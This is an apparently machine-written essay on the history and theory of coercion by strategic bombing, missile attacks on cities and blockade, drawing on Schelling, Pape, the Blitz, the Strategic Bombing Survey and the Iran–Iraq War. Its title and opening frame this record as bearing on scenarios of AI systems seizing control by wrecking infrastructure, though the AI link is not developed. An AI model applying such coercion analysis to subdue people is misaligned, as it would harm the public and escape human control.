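# Whether bombing and infrastructure attack make societies submit: the record and its bearing on AI takeover

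## How destruction is supposed to make a society give in

Strategic bombing is air attack meant to affect the outcome of a war directly, rather than to support troops in battle. Since the German raids on Britain in the First World War, states have used it, along with blockade, nuclear threats, the killing of leaders and more recently cyberattack, to try to make other societies give in. All these methods raise the question of whether a society will obey an attacker that can wreck what it depends on. The answer also bears on scenarios in which AI systems take control of humanity by disabling its infrastructure. The question needs careful wording because an attacker can get what it wants in two quite different ways.

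### Brute force and coercion

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of a 1966 book on military threats, the American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished taking something by brute force from coercing someone into handing it over. Brute force has to overcome an opponent's strength but can ignore the opponent's wishes. Coercion uses harm or the threat of harm to change what the opponent chooses to do. The same violence can serve either purpose. Schelling wrote that in the American wars against the Comanches, hunting them down to exterminate them was brute force, while raiding their villages to make them behave was coercion.

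Brute force can only accomplish things that don't require the target's cooperation. A policeman can knock a man out, but he needs the man's cooperation to walk him to jail, so he uses a hold that hurts until the man walks. Karl Mueller's *The Essence of Coercive Air Power* (2007), a primer for military planners, gives Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor as an example of nearly pure destruction. Iraq lost the reactor whatever its government decided. If Israel had wanted Iraqi officials to open their laboratories to inspectors, it would have needed their cooperation, and destruction alone would not have been enough.

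The boundary between coercion and conquest is less clear. The political scientist Robert Pape, in *Bombing to Win* (1996), draws it by whether the losing side could still organise resistance. By early May 1945 the German government could not, so the Allies had beaten Germany by brute force. Italy surrendered in September 1943, when the Allies held only a tiny part of the mainland, and Pape counts that as coercion even though the Allies had not expected it. Schelling also counted bargaining between a victor and a defeated enemy as coercion. Pape leaves it out because the victor has by then suffered all the losses of the war, and because threats against the defenceless nearly always work. Pape's narrower definition is more useful here, because the question is why a society that could go on fighting would stop.

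Schelling's next chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, further divides coercion into deterrence, which aims to keep an opponent from starting something, and "compellence", a word he coined for the effort to make an opponent act or stop acting. One can deter by laying a minefield and waiting, but compelling usually means starting to do harm and continuing until the opponent complies. That requires a deadline and a clear statement of how much compliance would be enough. Schelling's example is a landlord who wants a tenant out. Manhandling the family invites a fight, so the landlord turns off the water and electricity and lets the discomfort build.

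Writers on coercion have never agreed on terms. Pape writes "coercion" where Schelling wrote "compellence", and *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, reports that a draft American doctrine manual used "compellence" to mean brute force. Most writers agree that compelling is harder than deterring, though the figures supporting this are weak. Pape cites a study by Walter Petersen in which 24 percent of compellent threats succeeded, compared with 63 percent of deterrent ones. The gap disappeared once Petersen allowed for the losses each side expected from a war, and Pape doubts that the two samples were comparable.

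### From damage to concession

Methods of coercion differ in their targets but depend on much the same sequence. An attack does damage, the damage causes hardship (for civilians or for an army), the hardship puts pressure on the people who decide policy, and those people concede. Pape writes the sequence as force, targets, mechanism and political change, where the mechanism is how the damage leads to a political decision. Air planners have tended to focus on the targets. Mueller thinks a strategist should instead work out why an attack would change the enemy's mind before choosing what to hit.

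Any link in this chain can fail. Defences may stop the attackers, or engineers may repair the damage faster than expected. Factories find substitutes and households go without. Mueller lists the belief that societies are fragile mechanisms among the recurrent errors of air power theory. When people do suffer real hardship, they may blame the attacker, have no safe way to protest, or be too busy finding food and water. A government under heavy pressure may still refuse to give in, most obviously when its leaders think they will be killed if they concede.

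Planners often fail to distinguish these later links because they treat the enemy as one person. Schelling recalls that during the early raids on London in 1940, Churchill worried that Londoners might panic. To Londoners the bombs were pure violence, but to the government they were a source of inefficiency, because they made people late for work or afraid to go. A few casualties were not going to coerce Churchill. The word "morale" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean how people feel or whether they keep working and obeying, which frightened, miserable people may do for years.

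### Panic and the industrial web

The first theorists of air power expected bombing to work mainly by causing panic. Giulio Douhet, an Italian general, published *The Command of the Air* in 1921, when the stalemate of the trenches was still recent. Bombers could avoid such a stalemate by flying over the front. Air Force Magazine's *Apocalypse Then* (2013) reprints the central passages, in which some 20 tons of explosive, incendiary and gas bombs fall on a city centre within a few minutes. News spreads to cities not yet hit. No authority can keep order or production going, and the people, "driven by the instinct of self-preservation", rise up and demand an end to the war.

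Douhet's theory depended on several conditions all being true, as the historian Bret Devereaux points out in ACOUP's *Collections*: defenders had to be unable to intercept the bombers, crews had to find their targets and carry enough bombs to destroy them, and the bombed population had to give in. In 1928 Douhet predicted that 300 tons of bombs on civilian centres could end a war in a month. The German air force dropped about 40,000 tons on British cities during the Blitz of 1940 and 1941, and Britain fought on.

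Hugh Trenchard, who commanded Britain's long-range bombers in 1918 and then led the new Royal Air Force, held similar views on thinner grounds. In a despatch reported by The Spectator (1919), he put bombing's effect on morale at twenty times its material effect. Intelligence teams that studied the raids had found much more modest results than the official verdict, but The Spectator expected most Londoners to agree with Trenchard from their own experience. According to *Airpower in 20th Century*, the idea entered doctrine in the RAF's War Manual of 1928, which treated a nation's strength of will as the foundation of all its war efforts. Pape adds that British thinking combined the fear of air attack with the 1920s fear of communist revolution. Bombing industrial districts was expected to throw people out of work and lead the workers to overthrow their rulers.

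American airmen hoped for a similar collapse by less bloody means. In the mid-1930s, instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School, the senior college for US Army fliers, developed the theory of the "industrial web". They taught that war strains a modern economy so much that destroying a few well-chosen points would bring down the rest. A lecture in April 1939 applied the theory to New York. Cutting the aqueducts would bring thirst and a risk of fire, and could force an almost complete evacuation. Destroying the railway bridges would cut off food supplies. Bombing the power stations would halve water distribution by disabling pumps, spoil refrigerated food and leave homes without power.

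Historians disagree about what this collapse was meant to achieve. ACOUP describes the theory as a way to deprive the enemy's army of ammunition and fuel. Pape, who quotes the lectures at length, finds that they hardly mention military production and that the lecturers expected civilians to become so uncomfortable that they would demand surrender. From Balloons to Drones' *The Strategic Triangle* gives a similar account of two 1936 lectures, which aimed mainly at the people and sought "moral collapse". It adds that the school struggled to connect such effects to political ends. Pape's account of what the school taught before the war seems more accurate.

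Both services also had an interest in believing that air power could win wars by itself, since that gave them a stronger claim to independence and money than helping armies and navies did. *The Pre-History of Royal Air Force Area Bombing, 1917-1942*, a university thesis, traces the RAF's attachment to city bombing partly to its need to justify that claim and partly to a handful of long-range raids in the First World War.

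### A rule for when states concede

Neither Douhet nor the Tactical School had a good way to set hardship against what the victims were fighting for. Pape's rule does this. A state weighs what it may win by resisting against what resistance will cost, each multiplied by its probability:

R = p(B)·B − p(C)·C

Here B is the value of what the state may win by resisting, p(B) is the chance of winning it, C is the loss the state may suffer by resisting, and p(C) is the chance of suffering that loss. The state resists while R is positive and concedes when R falls below zero.

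Suppose a disputed province is worth 100 units to its government. The government gives itself an even chance of keeping the province, and the bombing is certain to cost it 30 units. Then R = 0.5 × 100 − 1 × 30 = 20, and the government fights on. If the attacker doubles the cost to 60, R drops to −10. R also drops to −10 if the attacker leaves the cost at 30 but beats back the defending army until the chance of keeping the province is only 0.2.

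The formula alone gives no reason to prefer one route over the other. Pape favours attacking p(B) because governments at war value territory very highly, nationalism makes them value it more, and conventional bombs rarely do enough harm to outweigh that value. Pape accepts that nuclear weapons could. The two terms do interact, however, because a state that would bear suffering while it had some hope of success has no reason to bear it once that hope is gone. At p(B) = 0.9 the attacker must inflict harm of more than 90 to tip the balance, whereas at p(B) = 0 harm of 5 is more than enough.

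C should include only the damage a government can still avoid by surrendering. Schelling wrote that harm coerces only if the victim anticipates it and can avoid it by giving way. A city that has already burned is lost whether or not the government surrenders. If an attacker can do 60 units of damage in all and the government has an even chance of success, R is −10 before the first raid. After the attacker has done 50 units of damage, it can threaten only 10 more, so R rises to 40 and the attacker has less leverage than before the bombing.

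This counts against Douhet's approach, which was to do the greatest damage in the shortest time. Pape observes that this makes sense only if people revolt because of present suffering rather than calculating what is still to come. Schelling instead proposed holding most of the destruction in reserve. Pape also argues that states at war become less willing to make concessions as their sacrifices mount, so past losses may even work against the attacker.

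A promise to stop bombing gives a government no more reason to concede than past damage does if the government doesn't believe it. If the government thinks there is a four-in-five chance that the bombing will continue after it concedes, then conceding saves it only a fifth of 60, which is 12, and R is 38. This problem is especially likely with compellence. An attacker who says "move back a mile" has no easy way to show that it will not demand a second mile, as Schelling noted, unless it has a long record of keeping its word.

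Nobody can measure B, and analysts may be tempted to infer afterwards that it was high because a state fought on. The rule also treats a whole government as a single decision-maker, though ministers, generals and citizens have different things to lose. It is useful mainly because an attacker who applies it must specify which quantity the bombs will change.

### Punishment, denial and decapitation

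Punishment coerces a society by hurting civilians or what they value, which raises C, the harm from resisting, until resistance is no longer worth it. Pape treats Schelling's slow escalation as a separate "risk" strategy because it raises the probability of future harm, but the threatened targets are essentially the same. Denial lowers p(B), the probability that resistance achieves its aims, by showing an opponent that its military plan will fail.

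Denial overlaps with brute force, because the surest way to convince an army that it will lose is to start beating it. This limits how much coercion saves. Even when it succeeds, it usually takes nearly as long and costs nearly as much as fighting to a finish, according to Pape's *Hammer and Anvil*, a 2022 restatement of the theory.

An attacker's strategy is not always clear from its targets. Bombing a power station may stop an arms factory and will probably also cut power to nearby homes. To identify the strategy, one has to know what the attacker expected to happen next.

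Decapitation means killing or isolating leaders so that a state stops functioning or changes policy. Its best-known advocate, the American air planner John Warden, sought both results. A new leader may care less about the stakes than the old one did, which lowers B. Paralyzing command lowers p(B), but it can also leave the government unable to comply. Compellence often requires the enemy government to use its authority, for instance to order its troops home, and a government that cannot reach its army cannot give that order. The attacker then has to achieve its aim by brute force.

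### What the attacker demands

Mueller holds that the outcome depends most on what the attacker demands. The demand was small in 1945, when French forces occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, which France hoped to annex as a minor frontier adjustment, and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Truman cut off the supplies on which the French army completely depended, and France gave in. In contrast, the American grain embargo of the Soviet Union after its 1979 invasion of Afghanistan used weak pressure to seek a very large concession, and Mueller finds it odd that anyone treats its failure as significant.

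A change of policy may do a government little harm beyond embarrassment. Giving up territory is a greater loss, especially when the territory is part of the homeland. Mueller thinks Pape's low opinion of punishment depends on stakes this high, and Pape allows that punishment can work when core values are not at stake. The more an attacker demands, therefore, the greater the risk that the target will fight, a trade-off that Sechser sets out formally in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*.

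Demands that threaten the regime itself add something that the simple rule leaves out, namely the cost of complying. Mueller's fuller version puts it in. A state complies when

B(comply) − C(comply) > p × [B(win) − C(win)] + (1 − p) × [B(lose) − C(lose)]

where p is the chance that resistance succeeds, and "win" and "lose" stand for successful and unsuccessful resistance. Take the government with a 0.2 chance of keeping its province and a cost of 30 either way. The right-hand side is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × (−30), or −10. If complying is worth zero, the government gives in, just as Pape's rule predicts. Now let the attacker also demand that the ministers stand trial, and suppose they count that as a loss of 40. Complying is worth −40, so they fight on, although they expect to lose.

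Unconditional surrender is the hardest demand to place on this scale, because the attacker won't say what the target would lose by complying, so the target has to guess. Pape argues that a society that expects genocide will not surrender, however hopeless its military position.

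## Bombing and missile attack on cities to break civilian will

British planners between the wars had little evidence of what bombing did to a city. German raids in the First World War had killed 1,413 people in Britain, according to *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015), a post on the British government's history blog. Of these, 836 died in the 52 raids that Gotha and Giant bombers made in the year from May 1917. In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated military planning, assumed that a new war might bring sixty days of bombing, with 600,000 dead and 1.2 million injured. The Air Ministry expected Germany to drop about 600 tons of bombs a day and, based on the earlier raids, expected each ton to kill or injure 50 people. Over sixty days, that gives the same total of 1.8 million casualties.

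Other departments planned on the same scale. According to the historian Harold James, the Home Office calculated that it would need 20 million square feet of timber a month for coffins, and the Ministry of Health expected four million psychological casualties within six months. Leading psychiatrists had told the ministry that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by two or three to one. According to Richard Titmuss's *Argument of Strain*, a chapter of Britain's official history of the war, they based their reasoning largely on soldiers of the First World War, and sometimes only on soldiers who had broken down. They believed that training and discipline protected soldiers from fear, and that civilians, who had neither, would behave like frightened children.

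### The Blitz

Germany dropped about 71,000 metric tons of bombs on Britain during the war and killed about 60,000 civilians, a little over 40,000 of them in the Blitz of September 1940 to May 1941. That is less than one death per ton, whereas the 1937 forecast implied about 17. *The expected holocaust* (2008), a post on the historian's blog Airminded, charts predicted and actual casualties, and the Blitz appears as a tiny blip. Much of the forecasters' error was therefore in how many people they expected bombs to kill, rather than in how they expected people to react. Britain never faced the attack that Douhet and the Air Ministry had imagined, so its endurance doesn't prove that people would have withstood one.

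The bombing was still heavy enough to show how people behave under long strain. On 9 September 1940, two days after the first mass raid on London's docks, the Ministry of Information's *Daily Report on Morale* (1940) recorded little panic and no defeatism in the worst-hit areas. It also described people leaving the East End with no plan, heading for places they thought safer, such as Paddington Station. Yet Greater London lost only about 12 percent of its civilian population between June 1940 and June 1941, compared with 17 percent between June and September 1939, when hardly any bombs had fallen. Titmuss cautions that the people most inclined to leave may already have gone.

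Most Londoners did not use the public shelters. At the peak, in the autumn of 1940, about one in seven spent the night in a shelter or Underground station, and by November six in ten were sleeping in their own homes. In the spring of 1941, officials worried about the thousands of people who walked out of Plymouth, Hull and Merseyside to the countryside every evening. But government researchers found that these "trekkers" lost no more time from work than people who stayed at home, unless bombs had seriously damaged their houses. Damage to houses was the only important cause of absence for personal reasons. Workers whose homes were beyond repair took an average of six days off, which Titmuss thought reasonable for finding somewhere to live and reuniting their families.

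Output also held up. British factories built about 15,000 aircraft in 1940 and 20,000 in 1941. In eleven war plants, workers missed 7.4 percent of their time between April and June 1941, about half of it through unauthorised absence.

Hospitals and clinics saw no rise in neurotic illness, suicides fell, and recorded drunkenness dropped by more than half. These figures may miss a good deal of distress. Croft (2016) recounts that Tom Harrisson, an anthropologist who studied British civilians during the war, complained in the *British Medical Journal* that people were glossing over the serious psychological effects of raids. According to *The Psychologist*, a doctor near Bristol reported more indigestion among his patients in August 1940 and put absence from work after severe bombing at 15 percent or more. In *Civilian Morale During the Second World War*, Jones, Woolven and colleagues (2004)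 re-examined the medical literature and found little sign that admissions for mental illness had risen appreciably, but they left open whether more people had suffered physical symptoms with no physical cause. They also suggest that civilians had little to gain from going into hospital. A soldier who broke down might get away from the front, but a civilian in hospital could still be in the bombed city.

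Titmuss attributed much of this endurance to what he called safety valves. People could send their children away, sleep in a shelter or walk out of town, and knowing they could helped even those who never did. Compensation, rest centres and meals after a raid made the losses easier to bear. Londoners also had little reason to trust any terms Hitler might offer. If they had thought they could end the bombing by pressing their government to accept German terms, these measures would not have mattered much.

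### How Germans felt and what they did

The Allied bombing of Germany was far heavier. In January 1943 Allied leaders at Casablanca ordered their bombers to wreck the German economy and undermine German morale "to the point where their capacity for armed resistance is fatally weakened". The leaders assumed that people who felt beaten would stop working and fighting.

In late July and early August 1943, the Royal Air Force (RAF) burned much of Hamburg in a firestorm and killed about 40,000 people. Germany's leaders briefly feared that more such attacks could quickly end the war, and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, told Hitler so. The RAF went on to destroy one city after another, but no later raid shocked Germany as much.

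The best evidence on civilians comes from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, which President Roosevelt set up in 1944. Its Morale Division interviewed 3,711 Germans in 34 towns in June and July 1945 and published the results in *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947). The researchers sorted the towns into four groups, which had received an average of 30,000, 6,000, 500 and 0 tons of bombs. They asked some of the people who had been bombed directly about the raids. They asked others, in both bombed and unbombed towns, general questions about the war and didn't raise bombing until near the end of the interview, to avoid suggesting answers.

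When asked what had been hardest for civilians, 94 percent of people in heavily bombed German towns named bombing, as did 88 percent in towns that had never been hit. Compared with people in unbombed towns, those in bombed towns trusted their leaders less and were more likely to want the war to end. The researchers found almost no evidence for the popular idea that bombing stiffens resistance. In a subset of 500 interviews, they judged that bombing had raised morale temporarily in 2 percent of cases and permanently in none. About a third of Germans blamed the Allies for the raids, while about half did not.

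The differences between towns were nevertheless small. Willingness to accept unconditional surrender was only six percentage points higher in bombed towns than in unbombed ones. People in unbombed towns typically concluded in mid-October 1942 that Germany would lose, while those in the most heavily bombed group did so at the beginning of August. The Morale Division argued, plausibly, that such comparisons understate the effect because news, air-raid alarms and evacuees spread the fear of bombing everywhere. But the larger cities, where most of the bombs fell, had often been hostile to the Nazis beforehand, which would exaggerate the effect.

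Another weakness of the interviews, which comparing towns could not remove, was that Germans were talking to their conquerors a few weeks after losing the war and had good reason to say they had long wanted it to end. The Survey checked the interviews against captured letters and German intelligence reports, which also described fear and gloom, but the German officials had no proper samples and some told their superiors what those superiors wanted to hear. Polls taken while attacks are still going on, as in Ukraine since 2022, at least avoid hindsight.

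Those officials divided morale into *Stimmung*, how people felt, and *Haltung*, how they behaved, and one report remarked that only *Haltung* really mattered. *Haltung* did decline, and the Morale Division estimated that in the last months of the war absence rose by at least 15 percent of scheduled hours and those who turned up were at least 10 percent less productive. It could not separate the effect of low morale from that of wrecked trams, illness and lost sleep, but it judged that the part due to morale was not crucial to the German war effort. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) similarly concluded that Germans lost faith in victory and in their leaders but kept working as long as they had the means.

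### Why heavier bombing added little

In the Morale Division's figures, most of the fall in morale came between no bombing and about 500 tons. Morale fell somewhat further up to 6,000 tons, then barely changed up to 30,000 tons, and on some measures, such as trust in leaders, it recovered slightly. Pape's rule would instead suggest that more bombs mean more pressure.

Part of the explanation is that people who had lost their homes or relatives had the lowest morale, and many of them had moved away from the worst-hit cities and so were not interviewed there. Heavier bombing also did less extra harm to individuals than one might expect. The share of people who had suffered serious personal harm or loss was only five percentage points higher in the 30,000-ton cities than in the 6,000-ton ones.

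The researchers' other explanation was apathy. They suggested that light bombing made people angry with the government, while heavy bombing left them little time for politics. Opponents of the regime in Hanover said that the raids had made their work harder, because people were too busy looking after their families to prepare for a revolution. The researchers admitted that they had too few measures of apathy to prove this, but they could show that fear had little to do with wanting to surrender. They made 36 comparisons between emotional reactions to bombing and other aspects of morale, and found a relationship in only three. Loyalty to the Nazi cause mattered much more. Committed Nazis in heavily bombed cities had higher morale than non-Nazis who had never been bombed.

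The Morale Division concluded that the Allies should have spread their bombs thinly over many towns, and thought that with better research the effect on morale might have been "perhaps even crucial". Its own evidence hardly supports this. By early 1944 three-quarters of Germans already thought the war was lost, and that had not brought its end any closer. Demoralizing more people would have achieved little unless they could also change what the government did.

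### The police and the relief office

Germans who wanted peace had no safe way to demand it. In 1944 the Gestapo, the secret police, arrested about one adult in 1,200 for a political or religious offence, and the number of death sentences rose every year of the war. The Morale Division estimated that the Gestapo arrested another 26,000 to 28,000 Germans that year for refusing to work. In March 1944 the Nazis' Security Service attributed the public's good behaviour mainly to pressure from the authorities and fear of punishment. The Survey's summary report concluded that Germans would have voted to leave the war well before the surrender if they had been free to.

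Terror can't be the whole explanation, because the British kept working without a Gestapo. In both countries bombing also made people more dependent on their government. Families that had lost their homes needed food, somewhere to sleep and money for new clothes, and in Germany much of this came through the Nazi Party, which ran the relief system. Food usually reached bombed-out people promptly until transport broke down. In Cologne an official paid a damage claim he considered preposterous because he thought it wiser than making an enemy of the applicant. Of the Germans interviewed, 58 percent said everything possible had been done for people after raids.

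The Nazi Party moved almost five million people out of bombed and threatened areas, hoping that looking after them would make them feel more dependent on the regime. Evacuees quarrelled with their hosts and spread alarm in towns that had not yet been hit, and by 1944 the programme was in disorder. The researchers still judged that morale would have been worse without it. Bombed people first needed their government for food and shelter, whereas Douhet had expected them to turn against it.

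### Oil, railways and the case for air power

Until the autumn of 1944 the RAF's attacks on cities had little effect on German war production. Most factories stood on the edges of cities, where they suffered less damage, and production usually recovered within a few weeks. Speer tripled armaments output, partly because German industry had been working well below capacity. Attacks on fuel and transport had a much greater effect.

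Most of Germany's fuel, and nearly all its aviation petrol, came from a few plants that made oil from coal. American bombers began a sustained attack on them in May 1944. The plants' output of aviation petrol fell from 175,000 tons in April to 30,000 in July and 5,000 in September. Germany put as many as 350,000 people to work on repairs and new underground plants, but the bombers came back each time production restarted. They held Leuna, the largest plant, to an average of 9 percent of capacity with 22 attacks that took 6,552 bomber flights. In early 1945 the German army gathered 1,200 tanks to stop the Russians at the Vistula, and lost them because they had no petrol.

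From September 1944 the bombers also broke up the railways and canals, which carried the coal that powered almost everything else. The number of freight wagons German railways loaded in a week fell from about 900,000 in August 1944 to 214,000 in early March 1945. The summary report called the attack on transport the decisive blow to the German economy. On 15 March 1945 Speer told Hitler that the economy would inevitably collapse within four to eight weeks.

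These attacks are the main reason the Survey judged that "Allied air power was decisive in the war in Western Europe". In *The Long Arm of the US Strategic Bombing Survey* (Air & Space Forces Association, 2008), Rebecca Grant points out that some later writers treated the Survey as proof of the evils of strategic bombing, although its verdict on air power was uncompromising. Grant also complains, fairly, that the Survey concentrated on the effects of bombing and neglected the conditions in which commanders had to work. The early raids were small and often missed, so it would be a mistake to judge what bombers could do from the results of 1943. The Allies dropped 150,700 tons on Germany in all of 1943 and 481,400 tons in the second half of 1944, by which time their fighters had beaten the German air force. That victory also made the invasion of France possible.

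But air power can be decisive in a war without making anyone give in. Attacks on fuel and transport mattered because tanks, aircraft and factories could not work without them, whatever Germans thought of Hitler. This was denial bordering on brute force. Hitler's government still did not surrender, and Allied armies overran Germany before the full effects of the collapse had reached the front. The Survey believed that the German armies would have had to stop fighting effectively within a few months anyway. If so, the cause would have been incapacitation, meaning the loss of the ability to organise resistance, even among people who still want to resist. Even that would have required almost complete control of the air and repeated attacks, because the Survey found no essential industry that a single attack had permanently put out of action.

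### Missiles on London, Antwerp and Israel

In June 1944 Germany had begun its own attempt to break a city, London, from a distance. The V-1 was a small pilotless jet aircraft loaded with explosive. The V-2, which followed in September, was a rocket that arrived faster than sound, so it gave no warning. Germany launched about 10,000 V-1s at England, and about 2,400 of them reached London. V-1s killed about 6,200 people in all. A little over 1,000 V-2s hit England and killed about 2,750. More than a million people left London that summer, many more than in the Blitz. The British government had no reason to make peace, since its armies were already in France and would soon overrun the V-1 launch sites there.

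After the Allies captured Antwerp, Germany fired more than 1,600 V-2s and several thousand V-1s at the city and its surroundings. The missiles killed around 4,000 people, including 567 in a single cinema. Here the main purpose was to deny the Allied armies the port they needed for supplies. The missiles were too inaccurate to close the port, and ships went on unloading.

The V-weapons did more to divert Allied bombers than to coerce the Allies. Between August 1943 and March 1945, Allied aircraft flew nearly 69,000 sorties and dropped about 120,000 tons of bombs on launching sites, factories and depots. That was between 4 and 5 percent of all the bombs they dropped in the European war, but the share was much larger at the height of the V-1 attacks in the summer of 1944. According to the Survey, bombing the launching sites appreciably delayed the first V-1s, but the raids on the research station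 at Peenemünde were ineffective.

The V-weapons were also meant to influence Germans. Demands for retaliation appear in the morale reports from June 1943, a year before the first V-1, and Nazi propaganda promised new weapons to keep people going. Germans who believed the promises were less willing to surrender. But about a quarter of civilians thought the whole propaganda campaign was a swindle, and 5 percent of those interviewed said, without being asked, that the weapons' failure to appear had convinced them Germany would lose.

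In 1991, during the American-led war to drive its army out of Kuwait, Iraq fired about 40 modified Scuds, Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, at Israel, which was not a party to the war. These attacks had a different purpose. Saddam Hussein wanted Israel to hit back, hoping Arab states would then leave the coalition. The explosions killed two people directly. Israelis feared gas more, because Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, and they sat in sealed rooms wearing gas masks. Of the roughly one thousand people who came to Israeli hospitals because of the attacks, only about a fifth had been hurt by the missiles. About half had acute anxiety, and some 230 had injected themselves with nerve gas antidote although there was no gas.

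The missiles produced something like the psychological casualties that British psychiatrists had predicted in the 1930s, but they failed to provoke Israel into retaliating or to split the coalition, as Iraq had wanted. Washington pressed Israel to stay out, sent Patriot missile batteries and assigned about 1,500 air strikes to the hunt for Scuds, although the searchers could not confirm that they had destroyed a single mobile launcher.

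### Did missiles on Tehran help end the Iran–Iraq War?

The most promising case for missile coercion comes from the earlier war between Iran and Iraq. Iraq invaded in 1980, but Iran drove it back and from 1982 was fighting on Iraqi soil to bring down Saddam. The two sides attacked each other's cities in several rounds known as the War of the Cities. For most of the war Iran had the advantage in missile attacks, since Baghdad lay close to the border and Tehran was out of range of Iraq's missiles. Iraq then gave its Scuds more fuel and a lighter warhead so that they could reach Tehran. Between 29 February and 20 April 1988 it fired about 190 of them at Iranian cities, some 135 at Tehran, and killed around 2,000 people. Iran fired about 75 missiles back, with no visible effect on Iraqi policy.

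Tehran emptied more than London had in the Blitz. At least a million people left, and by some estimates a quarter of the population or more, though the Iranian new year holiday in March added to the number. In July Iran accepted the ceasefire that the United Nations Security Council had called for a year earlier. That timing alone does not show that the missiles made Iran accept it.

The dates count against a simple version of that claim. Iran accepted the ceasefire almost three months after the missile attacks had stopped. By then its army had suffered a series of defeats, beginning in the last days of those attacks. Iraq retook the Faw peninsula on 17 and 18 April, the ground around Shalamcheh near Basra in late May and the Majnoon oilfields in late June. The US Navy sank or crippled several Iranian ships on the second day of the Faw battle, in retaliation for a mine that had damaged an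 American frigate. On 3 July an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The US government called this a mistake, but many Iranian leaders took it as a sign that the United States was entering the war on Iraq's side.

The missiles could still have mattered after the firing paused, because Iraq could have resumed at any time, possibly with worse missiles. In March 1988, while Tehran was under attack, Iraqi forces killed several thousand people with gas in the Kurdish town of Halabja. Residents of Tehran feared that Iraq would put gas in its missiles. It never did, but the fear helps explain why so many people fled warheads that each killed about ten people on average.

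The best evidence of why Iran's government accepted a ceasefire is a confidential letter that Ayatollah Khomeini, the supreme leader, wrote to senior officials in mid-July 1988. The former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani made it public in 2006. Khomeini wrote that his commanders saw no prospect of victory soon. The head of the Revolutionary Guards had told him that Iran could not go back on the offensive for five years, and then only with thousands more tanks and guns and with the Americans out of the Gulf. Khomeini also cited Iraq's wide use of chemical weapons, against which Iranian troops had too little protection, and ministers' reports that the state had run out of money, but he did not mention the missiles on Tehran. Oil prices had collapsed in 1986, and Iraq had been bombing Iran's oil terminals and tankers. Fewer men were volunteering for the front, which officials blamed on the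 lack of a quick victory.

The letter does not settle the matter, because a leader explaining himself to his officials may rather blame generals and accountants than admit that frightened civilians had influenced him. It does fit Pape's rule well. By July the commanders had told Khomeini that p(B), the chance of winning what Iran was fighting for, would be close to zero for years. When p(B) is that low, even moderate future harm can be enough to make a leader concede, and Iran faced more missiles on Tehran, gas at the front and an empty treasury. The demand was also modest, since Iran had to give up hope of overthrowing Saddam but kept its government and territory. The defeats had already made the decision necessary, and the missiles probably made it somewhat easier to take. There is little reason to think the missiles would have ended the war if Iran's army had still been winning.

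## Blockade and starvation

A blockade harms more slowly than bombing, but it can kill as many people. The attacker stops ships at sea or closes ports with mines, and the target loses imported food, fuel and raw materials, along with the exports that pay for them. This may work through punishment, if hungry civilians press their government to give in, or through denial, if an army without fuel or ammunition loses its battles. Blockading governments have usually hoped for both, so historians still argue about which effect mattered.

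### Why shortages take years and spare the army

Suppose a country grows 80 percent of its food and has a three-month supply of food in store when imports stop. It has to take a fifth of its food from the stores, so they last 15 months. If rationing cuts consumption by a tenth, the stores last two and a half years. But if the harvest also falls by an eighth because farm workers have joined the army, they last only 15 months.

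Germany was in roughly this position in 1914. Official experts estimated that it imported 20 percent of its calories but 42 percent of its fats, and concluded that it could hold out for many years. The historian Alan Kramer explains in 1914-1918-online's *Naval Blockade of Germany* why this was too optimistic. Two-thirds of male farm workers joined the army, which also took the horses, and by the end of the war farmers were planting nearly a third less land with wheat and potatoes.

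Substitutes can further delay a blockade's effect. Germany had imported all its saltpetre, used in explosives and fertiliser, from Chile. By the end of 1915 its chemical industry was making 90 percent of the nitrogen needed for explosives and 70 percent of what farmers wanted, largely by extracting it from the air. Trade can also be rerouted through neutral countries. In about the first year of the war, exports from New York to Germany fell from $91 million to $6 million, while those to Denmark, Norway and Sweden rose from $20 million to $104 million. Dutch farmers sold their produce to Germany, and the Netherlands imported food to replace it. The German chancellor privately told politicians that without the neutrals Germany would have lost the war in early 1916.

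When food does run short, the people who grow it eat first. German farmers kept back their crops or sold them illegally, especially after the government set maximum prices, and the rich bought food on the black market. The army made up about a tenth of the population but received 30 percent of the grain and 60 percent of the meat. About two-thirds of civilians, mostly in the cities, went short of food from 1915. Governments feed soldiers first because they need them to fight and, if necessary, to control hungry crowds. A blockade therefore does the most harm to the people who have the least say over whether the war goes on.

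Hunger can still bring down a government. Bread shortages in Petrograd helped start the Russian revolution of February 1917, and the tsar fell when soldiers sided with the crowds. Russia had been a major food exporter before the war, so its cities went hungry mainly because the railways failed and the countryside lacked labour. The new government kept fighting for another eight months, so the revolution did not immediately give Germany the peace it wanted.

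### Germany, 1914 to 1919

Britain and France closed the North Sea and the Channel at the start of the war, and from March 1915 they tried to stop all German trade. Germany still bought a lot from neutral countries until Britain and France persuaded them to limit their sales, beginning in 1915 and more effectively from late 1916. That winter the potato crop failed and city people lived on turnips.

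Estimates of the deaths differ widely. In December 1918, while Germany was campaigning to have the blockade lifted, the German health office blamed it for 763,000 civilian deaths. A 1928 German study attributed 424,000 civilian deaths to the war, plus about 209,000 from influenza. The demographer Jay Winter put the blockade's toll at 300,000, while Kramer gives a range of 478,500 to 800,000 deaths from diseases related to hunger. The estimates treat influenza and the months after the armistice differently. Civilian death rates also rose during the war in Britain, which did not go hungry, so food shortages cannot explain every extra death in Germany.

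The evidence on children is firmer. Cox (2013), in *War, Blockades, and Hunger*, analysed about 590,000 measurements that doctors and teachers took of German schoolchildren between 1914 and 1924. After allowing for age, sex, class and region, Cox found that children were 1.8 centimetres shorter in 1918 than in 1914, and 0.57 kilograms lighter in 1919. The difference was still small in 1916, and since height responds to food with a delay of about a year, the blockade had probably done children little harm by the end of 1915. Working-class children suffered most but recovered fastest, passing their pre-war weight by 1922. Cox attributes their recovery to foreign food aid for poor children.

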